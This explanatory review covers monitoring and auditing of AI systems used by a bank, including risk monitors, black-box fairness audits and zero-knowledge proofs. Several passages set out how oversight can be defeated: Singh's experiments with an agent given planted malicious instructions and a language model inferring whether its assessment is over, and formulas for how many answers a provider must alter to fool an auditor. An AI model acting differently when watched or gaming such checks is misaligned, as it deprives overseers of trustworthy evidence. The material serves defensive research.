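The language model that reads the bank's scanned payslips shows how this works. Suppose clerks check 100 payslips by hand and a second model checks another 1,500. The second model reports errors in 4% of its 1,500. On the clerks' 100 payslips, the clerks find six errors and the second model reports five, so it misses one error in every 100 payslips overall. The estimated error rate is:

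4% + (6% − 5%) = 5%

The correction removes the second model's bias on average, however bad that model is. A poor second model makes the estimate less precise, which delays the alarm, but it doesn't cause more false alarms. The method can also give the synthetic labels less weight if they have been unreliable.

The monitor uses such estimates to calculate a lower limit for the average error rate since launch. It raises an alarm when this limit exceeds an upper limit for the error rate before launch, plus a tolerance. Both limits allow for chance, and the lower one remains valid even if the monitor checks it constantly.

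In the experiments, each time step supplied one true label and 15 unlabelled inputs. The researchers compared their method with an older one that uses only the true labels:

| Task | Error rate passes the limit | Alarm with true labels only | Alarm with synthetic labels added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images that become noisier | Step 600 | About step 800 | About step 760 |
| Answering questions that become harder | Step 280 | About step 530 | About step 500 |

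The synthetic labels shortened the delay by 20% in the first task and 12% in the second. A method with no true labels raised no alarm during the image test. Better labelling models led to earlier alarms. In the question-answering task, the average alarm came at step 450 with GPT-4.1 and at step 509 with the weakest model tried. These gains are useful but modest. The researchers also allowed a total false-alarm chance of 25%, and a bank that insisted on 5% would wait longer for an alarm.

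The method suits payslips better than loans, because a clerk can check a payslip the same day but nobody can check today whether a borrower will repay next year. Averaging over the whole period since launch also hides a recent rise in errors. If the payslip reader's error rate was 5% for two years and then rose to 10%, the average would take six months to pass 6%, even if the monitor knew the true rates.

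Other researchers are studying how to use a limited labelling budget. *Prediction-Powered E-Values* (2025) combines synthetic labels with betting and can select the cases most worth labelling. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (2026) treats a change in the inputs as acceptable if the error rate stays below a set limit, so the bank would not get an alarm about younger applicants who repay as expected.

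### Estimating where the risk comes from

An alarm about the error rate doesn't show what caused the problem. *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) proposes a monitor that also estimates whether a problem comes from the data, the hardware or the model. The monitor treats the risk from each source as a hidden quantity that changes slowly, and infers all three from the system's visible inputs and outputs.

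The monitor repeatedly predicts the system's next behaviour, measures how surprising the actual behaviour is, estimates which source best explains it, and updates its own model. It can then restrict the system, for example by cutting off a data source. It learns to link behaviour to causes from a database of past cases in which experiments or investigations established the cause.

The paper illustrates the cycle with an assistant that gives doctors information about medicines. The monitor assigns a 96% probability to a cautious answer, but the assistant states confidently, and without a source, that two drugs need no special review. The surprise is −ln 0.04 = 3.2, above the threshold of 2.5. The monitor then rates the risk from the data at 0.977, far above the limit of 0.3, and the other two risks below 0.04. It requires two approved sources to agree before the assistant may give another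 confident answer.

Banerjee and Raju chose all these numbers for illustration, and they acknowledge that nobody has yet validated the framework experimentally. The theorem that limits the delay in detecting a change assumes that the monitor already knows the size of the change and uses it correctly from the moment the change happens, although in practice discovering the change is the hard part. The false-alarm theorem limits the rate only at any one moment, so false alarms can still accumulate over the system's lifetime. CENTRY is worth testing, but a bank has no evidence yet that it would correctly distinguish a data fault from a model fault.

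### Systems that behave well until they pass

The tests so far assume that nobody is trying to defeat them. Inderjeet Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, studies an adversary that leaves the system alone until it passes an assessment and interferes afterwards. If H is the number of cases after certification that nobody inspects, the expected number of additional harmful events is at least:

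H × (v − p) × (1 − γ)

Here p is the rate of harmful events in an honest system, v is the rate once the adversary interferes, and 1 − γ is the minimum probability that an honest system passes. Suppose the software company passes the assessment with a good model, then substitutes a cheap one that doubles the default rate from 5% to 10%. The bank makes 132,000 loans a year, and honest systems pass 95% of the time. The switch causes at least 132,000 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 6,270 additional defaults a year. The total grows in proportion to how long the cheap model is in use, so no finite assessment limits it.

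A stricter assessment doesn't help if honest systems still pass as often, because the dishonest one behaves identically until then. The result depends on several assumptions:

- The adversary can make the system look exactly like an honest one throughout the assessment.
- It finds out when the system has passed, and can still interfere afterwards.
- Nobody can revoke the certificate, and nobody inspects later outcomes.

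EU law doesn't fully match the last assumption, because it requires post-market monitoring and lets notified bodies withdraw certificates. But a credit-scoring provider that monitors its system only through a yearly questionnaire comes close to matching it.

Singh tested the idea on simulated banking tasks in which an adversary planted malicious instructions in the data an AI agent read. After certification, the agent broke a security rule in 96 of 192 tasks when the adversary interfered and in none of 191 when it did not. In another experiment, a language model acting as the adversary had to infer from unreliable hints whether the assessment was over. It put the probability that the assessment was over at 7% during the assessment and 74% afterwards. The hints increased the recorded violations, but this increase was uncertain when missing results were treated more cautiously.

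#### What continued monitoring can guarantee

Singh also proves that monitoring after certification can limit the damage. The monitor uses a betting score like the bank's, but divides the initial stake among many bets, each suited to a different rate of harmful events. The system stops permanently when the score reaches 1/a. For H of at least 8, the number of harmful events above the tolerated rate p₀ can then never exceed:

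√(½H × [ln(H/a) + (1 − p₀)/(4p₀)]) + 1

With a tolerated default rate of 5% and a = 5%, this limit is about 310 defaults for one month's 11,000 loans and about 1,140 for a year's 132,000, so it grows less than fourfold when the number of loans grows twelvefold. The limit holds even if the adversary knows the rule and can see the current score. A test that uses a single fixed bet has no such limit. For example, an adversary facing the bank's earlier test with b = 1 could hold the default rate at 6% and probably never trigger the alarm.

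In 48 trials with 24 tasks each, this monitor reduced violations from 12.0 to 3.8 per trial, compared with 4.7 for a fixed bet. It stopped the system in 45 of these trials and raised no false alarms in 48 other trials without interference. Part of the reduction came from the agent completing only about 12 of its 24 tasks on average, but violations per completed task also fell, from 0.50 to about 0.31.

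The tolerated rate must be at least as high as the honest system's rate, or false alarms will exceed the chosen limit. But setting it too high lets an adversary cause more harm without being detected. If the honest default rate is 4% and the bank tolerates 5%, an adversary can cause 1,320 defaults a year on top of the limit.

The monitor also needs each outcome before the system handles the next case. That is possible for a banking agent whose transactions someone can check immediately. But the bank would approve another 132,000 loans before the first 12-month result arrived, and stopping the system then would not undo them.

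The outcome records must also be trustworthy. If the bank records defaults as repayments, each false entry lowers the score when it should have raised it, and the mathematical guarantee no longer holds. A supervisor could reduce this risk by taking repayment data from a national credit register. The stop must also be permanent, because if the provider can restart the system with a fresh score after every alarm, the adversary gets a new allowance of harmful events each time.

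## Audits by sending test queries to the system

An outsider who doesn't trust the bank's records can test the scoring system directly. In a black-box audit, the auditor sends the system applications and looks for patterns in the answers, without seeing the model, its training data or the bank's files. This works for almost any system, but only if the auditor gets the same answers as ordinary applicants would.

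### The four steps

Suppose a consumer group checks whether the bank's system has a demographic parity gap of more than five percentage points:

1. It chooses 400 applications, 200 from group A and 200 from group B.
2. It submits them and records which ones the system approves.
3. It calculates the gap. If the system approves 112 applications from group A and 100 from group B, the rates are 56% and 50%, and the gap is six points.
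4. It compares the gap with the threshold. Six is more than five, so the system fails.

The auditor chooses the cases and calculates the results, so the method does not depend on the provider as long as the auditor has a right to send queries. But with 200 applicants per group, chance can easily shift the measured gap between groups by five percentage points, so a serious audit needs far more cases.

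### Choosing the cases

The choice of test cases determines what an audit measures. If an auditor submits each application to a bank's lending system twice and changes only the applicant's sex, a gap in the results shows that the system treats men and women differently because of their sex. The gap between men and women among the bank's real customers also depends on their incomes and debts, so to measure it the auditor needs applications that resemble the real ones. Real applications contain private data, and few auditors have enough of them.

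Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) propose in *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* that several auditors combine their results. They simulated 20 auditors testing a language model that labels online comments as toxic. When all the auditors had a similar mix of comments, the middle 90% of their gap estimates spanned 14 points. When the mixes differed strongly, this range grew to 181 points, and many auditors got the direction of the gap wrong.

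Averaging such estimates doesn't help, but adding up the counts does. Suppose two consumer groups audit the bank:

| | Group A approved | Group B approved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor 1 | 60 of 100 | 0 of 2 | 60 points |
| Auditor 2 | 60 of 100 | 50 of 98 | 9 points |
| Combined counts | 120 of 200 | 50 of 100 | 10 points |

Averaging the two auditors' gaps gives about 35 points, which is far too high because the first auditor had only two applicants from group B. Combining their counts gives the same result a single auditor would get from all 300 applications, and neither auditor has to show the other any applicant's form.

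When auditors share counts, a dishonest one could report false numbers. In one simulation, two dishonest auditors among 22 made a model with a 23-point gap appear fair. Biswas and colleagues therefore limit how many queries each auditor contributes per round, and give less weight to auditors whose reports don't fit their own earlier ones. With 23% of the auditors dishonest, the error stayed between two and five points. The method protected least well against small gaps near the threshold, and it depends on dishonest auditors not cooperating with one another.

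An auditor can also save queries by using earlier answers to choose each new case. In *Audit Me If You Can*, Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) estimate the gap between groups in how well a system ranks their cases. They train two stand-in models that both fit the answers so far, one with the largest possible gap and one with the smallest, and then query the cases on which the two disagree most. For a hate-speech classifier that they had deliberately biased, they needed 144 queries to get within 0.02 of the true gap, compared with 5,956 for random sampling balanced across groups. For GPT-4.1-mini, which guessed people's occupations from their biographies, they needed 340 instead of 1,748.

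These savings depend on the provider answering honestly. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) shows that if the provider can alter its answers and the model is flexible enough to fit almost any pattern, no strategy for choosing test cases beats choosing them at random.

Providers worry that an auditor who collects enough of a model's answers could copy it. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, avoid reconstructing the model by asking only for comparisons between members of different groups. Their method finds the largest gap between any two of several groups, but they conclude there is a fundamental trade-off between keeping a model confidential and auditing it reliably.

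### Whether users get the same answers

Testers and users can get different answers even if nobody is dishonest. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026), Wang, Baumann and colleagues sent identical prompts to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the programming interface (API), which testers normally use, and the chat website. Across nine benchmarks, accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. The largest difference was 28.4 points, for Claude Haiku 4.5 on a test of whether a model sides with users regardless of who is right.

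The researchers tried to reproduce the websites' behaviour by changing the API's settings and adding published versions of the chatbots' hidden instructions, but this did not reliably remove the difference. They also could not confirm that the websites and the API used the same version of each model. An auditor of the bank's system faces a simpler version of this problem, because querying the model directly will not reveal errors in the bank's web form.

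Official research access can be incomplete too. EU law requires the largest online platforms to give researchers access to public data. In *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) recorded more than 4,000 posts that Instagram and TikTok showed to test accounts, then looked for them through the platforms' research interfaces. Up to about half were missing. According to internal documents described by the trade publication Carrier Management (2025), Meta knew that Japanese regulators searched its public advertising library to test how well it dealt with scams, and its staff worked on what those searches returned.

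#### Model switching

A provider could also give auditors one model and users another, which is called model switching. Some resellers of AI models seem to supply a different model from the one they advertise. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 24 model connections sold by three unofficial resellers. They compared patterns in the answers with those of the official models, and 11 of the 24 failed this identity check. On medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google's own service but about 37% through the resellers.

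A match in answer patterns is strong evidence of a model's identity but not proof. The study also covers unofficial resellers, so it provides little evidence of how often an established credit-scoring company would switch models. It does show that customers can pay for one model and receive another without noticing.

A provider can alter the answers it gives an auditor so that an unfair system appears to meet a fairness threshold. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues prove in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) that if the provider controls the auditor's only source, the auditor cannot distinguish such answers from those of a fair system, even by sending more queries. They propose comparing the answers with a second source outside the provider's control, such as the website that ordinary users see.

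The two sources don't have to match perfectly. In a test on US census data, the researchers inferred people's sex from their names and were right 94.2% of the time. An honest provider would therefore still produce about seven mismatches in 127 comparisons, so the auditor would look for clearly more than that. With 750 queries and 127 comparisons, the researchers detected manipulation 70% of the time. The auditor must estimate the normal rate of mismatches without the provider's help, because a dishonest provider could exaggerate it to explain away real discrepancies.

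The bank's supervisor could get a second source by submitting applications under a cover identity. Cryptographic proofs and trusted hardware are instead meant to tie each answer to a particular model.

### How few answers can change the result

Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, calculate how many answers a dishonest provider would have to alter to pass. They assume that it knows which queries come from the auditor and can change any answer. The minimum is:

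m ≥ (true gap − threshold) × size of the smaller group

The true gap here is the one that honest answers to the auditor's cases would show. The formula follows from the effect of changing one answer. In a group of 200, one changed answer moves the approval rate by 1/200, or half a percentage point. The effect is largest in the smaller group, so each change can reduce the gap by at most one divided by that group's size.

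The consumer group found a gap of six points, one above its threshold, so the provider would need to alter only 0.01 × 200 = 2 of the 400 answers to hide the excess. With a ten-point gap, the provider would need to alter ten. If group B made up only 40 of the 400 applications, altering one answer would be enough to hide a one-point excess. Audits are therefore easiest to defeat when they concern small minorities.

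#### Check questions

The auditor can include some check questions, which are applications whose real outcome it already knows. For example, customers might share their forms and the bank's decision letters. If the system gives a different answer in the audit, the auditor has detected a manipulation. The chance of this is:

1 − (1 − qm/n)ᵏ

The chance that check questions detect an alteration is 1 − (1 − qm/n)ᵏ, where n is the number of answers, m is the number altered, k is the number of check questions, and q is the chance that the provider can't tell a check question from the others. With two alterations among 400 answers, five check questions and q = 0.8, this is 1 − (1 − 0.004)⁵, or about 2%. With 50 check questions, it would rise only to 18%.

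### Hiding the sample from the provider

Godinot and colleagues propose a protocol in which the provider never learns which answers count:

1. The auditor and the provider agree on a large pool of applications, say 2,000.
2. The provider runs all of them through its system and sends the auditor a commitment to the answers, so it can't change them later.
3. The auditor picks 400 of the 2,000 at random and retrieves only those answers, without revealing which ones it picked.
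4. The auditor calculates the gap in the sample and compares it with the threshold.

The third step uses private information retrieval. Suppose the pool has four answers, 1, 0, 1 and 1, where 1 means approved, and the auditor wants the third. It writes the list 0, 0, 1, 0, with a 1 in the position it wants, and encrypts each number. The encryption allows the provider to do arithmetic on the numbers without reading them. The provider multiplies each encrypted number by the answer in the same position and adds up the results:

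0 × 1 + 0 × 0 + 1 × 1 + 0 × 1 = 1

The provider sees only an encrypted total. The auditor decrypts it and gets the third answer.

The method is fast. Godinot and colleagues measured about one millisecond per retrieval, not counting preparation, from a 128-kibibyte database, which could hold a million yes-or-no answers. The auditor sees no more answers than in an ordinary audit, so the provider reveals no more of its model.

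#### Would a provider have to alter more answers?

A dishonest provider would have to fix its answers for the whole pool before anyone drew the sample. Godinot and colleagues prove that it can pass with a probability of at least 1 − δ by altering this many answers:

(true gap − threshold + √(2 ln(4/δ) / n_min)) × N_min

The smaller group has n_min members in the sample and N_min in the pool, and the true gap now means the gap in the pool. The square root is a safety margin, because an unlucky sample could show a larger gap than the pool. Suppose both groups are the same size, the true gap is one percentage point above the threshold, and the provider wants a 95% chance of passing. The margin is √(2 ln 80 / 200) = 0.209, so the provider alters (0.01 + 0.209) × 1,000, or about 220 answers. Five check questions with q = 0.8 would then have a 37% chance of detecting the manipulation, compared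 with 2% when the sample isn't hidden.

The theorem by Godinot and colleagues gives a number of altered answers that is enough for a deceptive provider to pass reliably, but fewer might also be enough. The theorem therefore doesn't prove their claim that the protocol "forces" such a provider to alter substantially more answers. A more exact version of the formula in the paper's appendix reduces the number from 220 to 198.

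The formula also needs a threshold above about 21 points here, because the provider can't reduce a gap below zero. The following table therefore assumes a true gap of 26 points and a threshold of 25. The chances of passing are approximate calculations made for this example and do not come from the paper:

| Altered answers in the pool of 2,000 | Chance of passing | Chance of detection with 5 check questions | Chance of detection with 50 check questions |
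|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 40% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | About 50% | 2% | 18% |
| 80 | About 95% | 15% | 80% |
| 220 | Over 99% | 37% | 99% |

Ten alterations reduce the pool's gap to exactly 25 points, so the sample's gap is below the threshold about half the time. A provider that accepts those odds has the same 2% chance of being detected as in an ordinary audit. Even a provider that alters nothing passes about 40% of the time, because the sample is small and the gap is close to the threshold.

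Hiding the sample still helps, because a provider then needs about 80 alterations to be fairly confident of passing, whereas two guarantee a pass in the ordinary audit. Judging by the table, an auditor should also collect more check questions, since going from five to 50 makes a bigger difference than hiding the sample does.

A threshold as high as 25 points would be useless for most fairness audits. With the consumer group's threshold of five points, a sample of 400 is too small, because the system would fail the audit by chance about a quarter of the time even if the pool had no gap.

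#### Results on real data

Godinot and colleagues applied their formulas to models trained on three datasets: credit-card defaults, the COMPAS data on reoffending, and HateDay, a collection of posts from Twitter. They set each threshold at half the model's true gap and assumed that the provider wanted an 80% chance of passing. They did not stage any audits, but calculated the number of alterations and the chance of detection. These are five of their seven results, with 50 check questions:

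| Data and groups compared | True gap | Alterations, ordinary audit | Alterations, hidden sample | Detection, ordinary audit | Detection, hidden sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit, gender | 2.8 points | 38 of 6,750 | 152 of 13,500 | 20% | 36% |
| Credit, marriage | 0.9 points | 14 of 6,750 | 56 of 13,500 | 8% | 15% |
| COMPAS, gender | 14.8 points | 20 of 1,389 | 79 of 2,778 | 44% | 68% |
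| COMPAS, race | 16.4 points | 39 of 1,389 | 156 of 2,778 | 68% | 90% |
| HateDay, language | 0.8 points | 7 of 18,225 | 26 of 36,450 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

Hiding the sample often roughly doubles the chance of detection, but this is largely due to how the researchers set up the comparison. According to the formula, the provider could not reach an 80% chance of passing in any of the seven cases, because the safety margin was larger than the threshold, so the researchers used the number of alterations that would remove the whole gap. In the ordinary audit, the provider has to remove only half of it. Removing twice as much of the gap means altering about twice the share of answers, which also roughly doubles the chance of detection when that chance is low.

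The HateDay result is weak with either method. The smaller language group made up only about 8% of the posts and the gap was less than one point, so a few altered answers were enough to hide it. Godinot and colleagues recommend a large pool with enough members of every group, and a sample without severe imbalance. For the bank, this could mean sampling equal numbers of minority and majority applicants, even if it takes several months to collect enough applications from a minority with 500 applicants a month.

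The pool must also resemble the system's real workload. The commitment proves only that the provider didn't change its answers after the sample was drawn up, not that customers get the same answers.

### Comparing the answers with private reference data

An auditor who can't find out how the system treats real users may still know what the right answers are. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot et al., 2025) uses such knowledge to look for signs of manipulation. The auditor sends the system cases with known outcomes, runs the usual fairness test on the answers, and counts how often they disagree with the known outcomes. An accurate system should rarely disagree, so too many disagreements suggest that the provider has altered the answers.

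Suppose the auditor has 400 past loans and knows which borrowers repaid. It decides that a system whose answers have not been altered should be wrong about at most 80 of them (20%). If the bank's system is normally wrong about 72, altering two answers would bring the total to at most 74, and the auditor would not notice. Altering 20 answers could bring it to 92 and alert the auditor.

The auditor must keep the reference data private. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that a provider that knows exactly which answers the auditor would find plausible can always choose a set of answers that looks both fair and honest. The proof assumes that such a set exists, but if it didn't, the auditor would already know that the system was unfair. A public dataset of old loans would therefore offer no protection against a determined provider.

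The researchers tested the method on two tasks. One was to predict from census data whether people in Minnesota had a job, comparing white people with everyone else. The other was to recognise features such as a smile in photos of celebrities, comparing men with women. Altered answers could hide a gap of 10 to 20 percentage points between the groups, which in most cases was the model's entire gap.

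They then set the limit for disagreements at the error rate of the most accurate model they had trained, and increased the number of queries from 100 to 5,000. For recognising smiles, the gap that a provider could hide without exceeding the limit fell to zero. In the other three cases, a provider could still hide some unfairness however many queries the auditor sent. Smiles are easy to recognise, so good models make few mistakes and altered answers stand out, whereas altered answers look like ordinary errors in tasks where even good models often make mistakes.

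The limit is also hard to set. An honest provider whose model is slightly worse than the best one would exceed the limit used in this experiment and look dishonest. A looser limit would avoid this but leave more room for manipulation.

This method is hard to apply to credit scoring. Repayment is hard to predict, so even an honest provider's system makes many mistakes, and outcomes become known late or never. The method suits the provider's payslip reader much better, because a good one should rarely be wrong.

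### After the audit

A provider can pass an audit honestly and replace the model the next day. *Fairness Auditing* (2026) finds that one-off certification leaves room for later changes in every case outside the audit. Larger audits bring diminishing returns, and some manipulation remains possible unless the auditor covers nearly every case the provider could change. The consumer group's 400 applications are a tiny share of the 240,000 the bank handles in a year.

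Repeated audits reduce this problem. A conventional credit-scoring system gives the same application the same score every time, so an auditor can include old applications among the new ones in each audit. If an old application gets a different result, someone has changed the system or its settings, and the auditor can ask the provider what changed and whether it tested the new version.

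## Zero-knowledge proofs that a system met a requirement

An audit that uses test queries covers a few hundred applications, and the system may treat them differently from real ones. A supervisor could avoid both problems by inspecting the model and every decision, but the provider wants to keep its model secret, and the applications contain private data. A zero-knowledge proof lets a company prove a statement about data without showing the data, such as "our approval gap last year was below five percentage points".

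Whoever produces the proof needs both the model and the applications. The provider has both if it runs the scoring on its own servers. Alternatively, the provider could let the bank run a full copy of the model, so that the bank can produce proofs for its supervisor.

### What the proof guarantees

The bank first sends the supervisor a commitment to its model, so it can't change the model later without the supervisor noticing. It then proves that this model's approval gap was below five points. Such a proof has three properties, which Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi (2024), in *OATH*, define for machine-learning models:

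- *Completeness* means that an honest bank succeeds. If the gap is three points and both sides follow the rules, the supervisor accepts the proof.
- *Soundness* means that a dishonest bank fails. If the gap is nine points, the bank can't convince the supervisor otherwise, except with a very small probability, whatever it sends.
- *Zero knowledge* means that the supervisor learns that the gap is below five points and almost nothing else. It doesn't see the model's weights or anyone's income, even if it breaks the rules to try to find out.

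#### Counting approvals without seeing them

OATH, a system for proving fairness, relies on simple arithmetic to hide each value. Let x be 1 if the bank approved an application and 0 if it refused. The bank holds x and a number called a tag, M. The supervisor holds a secret key K, which is different for each application, and another secret number Δ, which is the same for all of them. They satisfy:

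M = K + Δ × x

A preliminary exchange gives the bank its tags without revealing the keys to it, or x to the supervisor. Every result is the remainder after division by a prime number. In this toy example, the prime is 101 and Δ is 37:

| Application | x (bank) | M (bank) | K (supervisor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, approved | 1 | 57 | 20 |
| 2, approved | 1 | 82 | 45 |
| 3, refused | 0 | 66 | 66 |
| Total | 2 | 205, remainder 3 | 131, remainder 30 |

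The bank announces two approvals and a total tag of 3. The supervisor calculates 30 + 37 × 2 = 104, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 101. The tags match, so the supervisor accepts the count without learning which applications the bank approved. To claim three approvals, the bank would need the tag 40, which it could find only by guessing Δ. Its chance of guessing correctly is 1 in 101 here and negligible with the much larger numbers that real systems use.

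OATH hides the totals too, and the bank proves with the same kind of arithmetic that the gap is below the limit. Each side can add hidden numbers on its own, but multiplying them requires messages between the two sides. Computing a model's score involves many multiplications, so proofs about large models require a lot of communication.

Only the supervisor can check this kind of proof, because only the supervisor has the keys. A consumer group that distrusts the supervisor would need a type of proof that anybody can check.

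### How OATH works

OATH is designed to prevent two ways of cheating that a proof about a model alone would miss. A bank, for example, could prove fairness on an easy set of old applications, or prove that one model is fair and then use another for real applicants.

#### Certifying the model

The bank trains its model by any method it chooses, then commits to the model and a set of past applications. It may then adjust the score needed for approval in each group until the gap between the groups' approval rates is small enough. For each past application, it proves that the committed model gives the recorded answer. It counts the approvals in each group, as in the toy example, and proves that the two approval rates differ by no more than the limit.

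Setting different cut-offs for men and women could itself break anti-discrimination law. The proof doesn't require separate cut-offs, so a bank whose model meets the limit with a single cut-off can use it for both groups.

#### Recording live decisions

When somebody applies for a loan, the bank and the applicant proceed as follows:

1. The two sides jointly generate a random number, which some models need to produce an answer.
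2. The applicant sends the form and signs the form and the number together.
3. The bank checks the signature, runs the model, and returns the answer with its own signature on the form, the number and the answer.
4. The applicant checks the bank's signature, hashes all three items together and sends the hash to the supervisor.

In practice, software on the applicant's phone or computer would do this. The supervisor learns nothing about the form from the hash. Applicants can post their hashes to a public server, so the supervisor doesn't have to be online. If a later check fails, the signatures show whether the bank or the applicant lied.

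A bank can leave a refusal out of an ordinary log. Here the hashes come from the applicants, so the supervisor still has a hash for that refusal.

#### Auditing the decisions

At the end of the year, the bank commits to its record of every decision and proves that the gap across all of them is below the limit. The supervisor then picks a random sample from each group. For each sampled decision, the bank must prove that the certified model gives the recorded answer and that the record matches the applicant's hash. The supervisor still doesn't see the records, but it learns how many people from each group applied. The applicants don't have to take part.

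The bank counts every decision, so the gap is exact. The consumer group had to allow for chance because it tested a sample of 400 applications. Here, the sample is used only to find false records.

Franzese, Shamsabadi and two colleagues published a later version at NeurIPS, *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2025). This version has only two phases, one for recording decisions and one for the audit, according to *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Online Fairness* (2026), an MIT student project by Rathi, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues that extends OATH. This makes sense, because a fairness test on old applications adds little once the bank has to prove fairness on the real ones.

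### Why a random sample is enough

Suppose 1% of the bank's recorded answers are false. A single random check has a 99% chance of missing them, so the chance that 300 checks find none is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The supervisor needs about 300 checks whether the bank made 20,000 decisions or a million, as long as the bank commits to its records before it knows which ones the supervisor will check.

The guarantee that Franzese and colleagues prove concerns the fairness gap instead of the share of false answers. If false records change the measured gap by ε, the chance of catching the bank is at least:

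1 − (1 − ε/2)ᵏ

Here k is the number of checks in each group. The ε/2 appears because the bank can divide its changes between the groups. To hide one percentage point of the gap, it could lower group A's recorded approval rate and raise group B's by half a point each. However it divides the changes, at least one group contains at least 0.5% false decisions, and the probability that all k checks in that group miss them is at most 0.995ᵏ.

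The following table shows the highest chance of escaping detection that this formula allows. The bottom row and the first figure in the middle row are also in *OATH* (2024):

| Checks per group | Gap hidden: 1 point | Gap hidden: 0.5 points | Gap hidden: 0.25 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 22% | 47% | 69% |
| 1,000 | 0.67% | 8% | 29% |
| 3,800 | 0.0000005% | 0.007% | 0.9% |

With 300 checks per group, the formula allows a 22% chance that the bank escapes detection, compared with 5% in the simple calculation. The formula is conservative because it counts the checks in only one group. If 0.5% of the decisions in each group are false, any of the 600 checks could find one, and the bank escapes only about 5% of the time.

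#### When the bank changes people's groups

The formula appears to fail if the bank falsifies applicants' groups instead of its decisions. Suppose 120,000 people from group A and 6,000 from group B apply in a year, and the bank approves 60% of A and 50% of B. If it then lists 112 refused members of B as members of A, B's recorded approval rate rises to 51% and the gap shrinks by about one point.

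All 112 false records are now among the 120,112 people listed under A. With 3,800 checks in that group, the supervisor misses all of them about 3% of the time, far above the limit in the table. The sample from group B can't reveal any of them, because everyone still listed there really belongs to it.

Rathi and colleagues report that the published version also validates applicants' sensitive attributes. This should prevent the trick if the check covers every record. If it covers only a sample, a supervisor should make many more checks in the larger group.

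### What the proofs cost

Before OATH, a system called FairProof could prove to each applicant that a neural network treated similar people alike. Franzese and colleagues compared the two systems on a tiny network with 130 parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and estimated the resources OATH would need for larger networks. The offline times assume that the company spreads the work over a million decisions and checks 7,600 of them.

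| System | Parameters | Time while the applicant waits | Offline time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairProof | 130 | 236 seconds | 80 seconds |
| OATH | 130 | 0.23 seconds | 0.006 seconds |
| OATH (estimate) | 62,000 | 0.23 seconds | 0.12 seconds |
| OATH (estimate) | 23.5 million | 0.23 seconds | 6.1 seconds |
| OATH (estimate) | 42.5 million | 0.23 seconds | 9.7 seconds |

With FairProof, each applicant would wait about four minutes, and one computer would need 73 days to process a month's 20,000 applications. The two systems aren't fully comparable, because FairProof proves a different kind of fairness and gives a guarantee for every answer. OATH is much faster because the applicant receives only a signed answer, and the bank produces the proofs later for a small sample.

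These times come from the 2024 version. The researchers simulated both parties on one laptop, so the times exclude network delays. The change from three phases to two could also alter the offline times.

#### A credit score compared with a large network

OATH is already practical for a simple credit score. With logistic regression, a standard method that gives each input a fixed weight, an audit with 7,600 checks took about 83 minutes. The number of checks doesn't have to grow with the number of decisions, so the bank could audit a year's 240,000 applications in not much more time.

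The figure of 9.7 seconds per decision for the largest network is more misleading. For a million decisions, it comes to about 112 days of computing. Most of this time is fixed, so the bank would need nearly all of it for 240,000 decisions too, or about 40 seconds per decision.

The total is so high because proving one answer from this network takes about 535 seconds, and the company has to prove 7,600 sampled answers and another 10,358 on the past cases used for certification. Leaving out certification, which accounts for more than half of the work, could cut the total to about 47 days. A company could also divide the proofs among many computers.

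Newer methods are faster for another common type of credit model, which adds up the results of many small decision trees. *AudiFair* (Masserova, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) produced a proof for 10,000 records and a model with 100 trees in 42 seconds, and the auditor could check it in two seconds.

Language models are still far from such speeds. The bank's payslip reader might have billions of parameters, compared with 42.5 million for the largest network in the table. Priveri, a system that splits a language model's work among several companies instead of using a full zero-knowledge proof, took 22 seconds to produce one token (a word or part of a word). At that rate, a 50-token summary of a payslip would take about 18 minutes.

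### Proving a single decision

A supervisor may want to know only whether the approved model produced a particular score. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) describes ZKMLOps, which organises this kind of audit. In the paper's example, a bank must prove to an auditor that its credit-risk scores come from a declared model.

The bank commits to the model and to a list of test applications that its regulator has approved. It then produces a proof that the committed model gives a stated score for an application on the list. The proof for a logistic-regression model is 33 kilobytes. The auditor can check it in about 0.14 seconds, even months later and without contacting the bank.

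Producing this proof took 594 milliseconds, about 126,000 times as long as the 4.7 microseconds needed to calculate the score. The ratio is so large because calculating a credit score takes very little computation. The bank could prove all 20,000 of its monthly scores in 3.3 hours on one workstation, plus some time for file handling. For a small neural network with 7,800 parameters, each proof took 732 milliseconds, about 23% longer.

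Proofs for five versions of an image-recognition network all took between 7.7 and 7.9 seconds, although the largest version does about 30 times as much arithmetic as the smallest. The researchers explain that their software padded all five computations to the same length. Because of this padding, and because they ran each version only once, the timings are weak evidence that proofs for much larger models would be equally fast.

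#### Proving one score in a thousand

Scaramuzza and colleagues also tested sampling, in which the bank proves only some scores and links the rest in a hash chain. They report that the average time per logistic-regression score fell to 1.49 milliseconds when they proved one in a thousand. They describe this as four orders of magnitude faster than proving every score, but it is about 400 times faster.

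Even that figure is unreliable, because the sample was too small. The researchers ran 300 inputs three times, and proving one in a thousand would produce only 0.9 proofs on average. For logistic regression, the average time suggests that the sample happened to include about two proofs. For the neural network, the sample can't have included any, because the reported average of 4.8 microseconds is less than the 6.7 microseconds it takes to calculate a score without a proof. Multiplying the time for one proof by one thousandth gives a better estimate for logistic regression, about 0.6 milliseconds.

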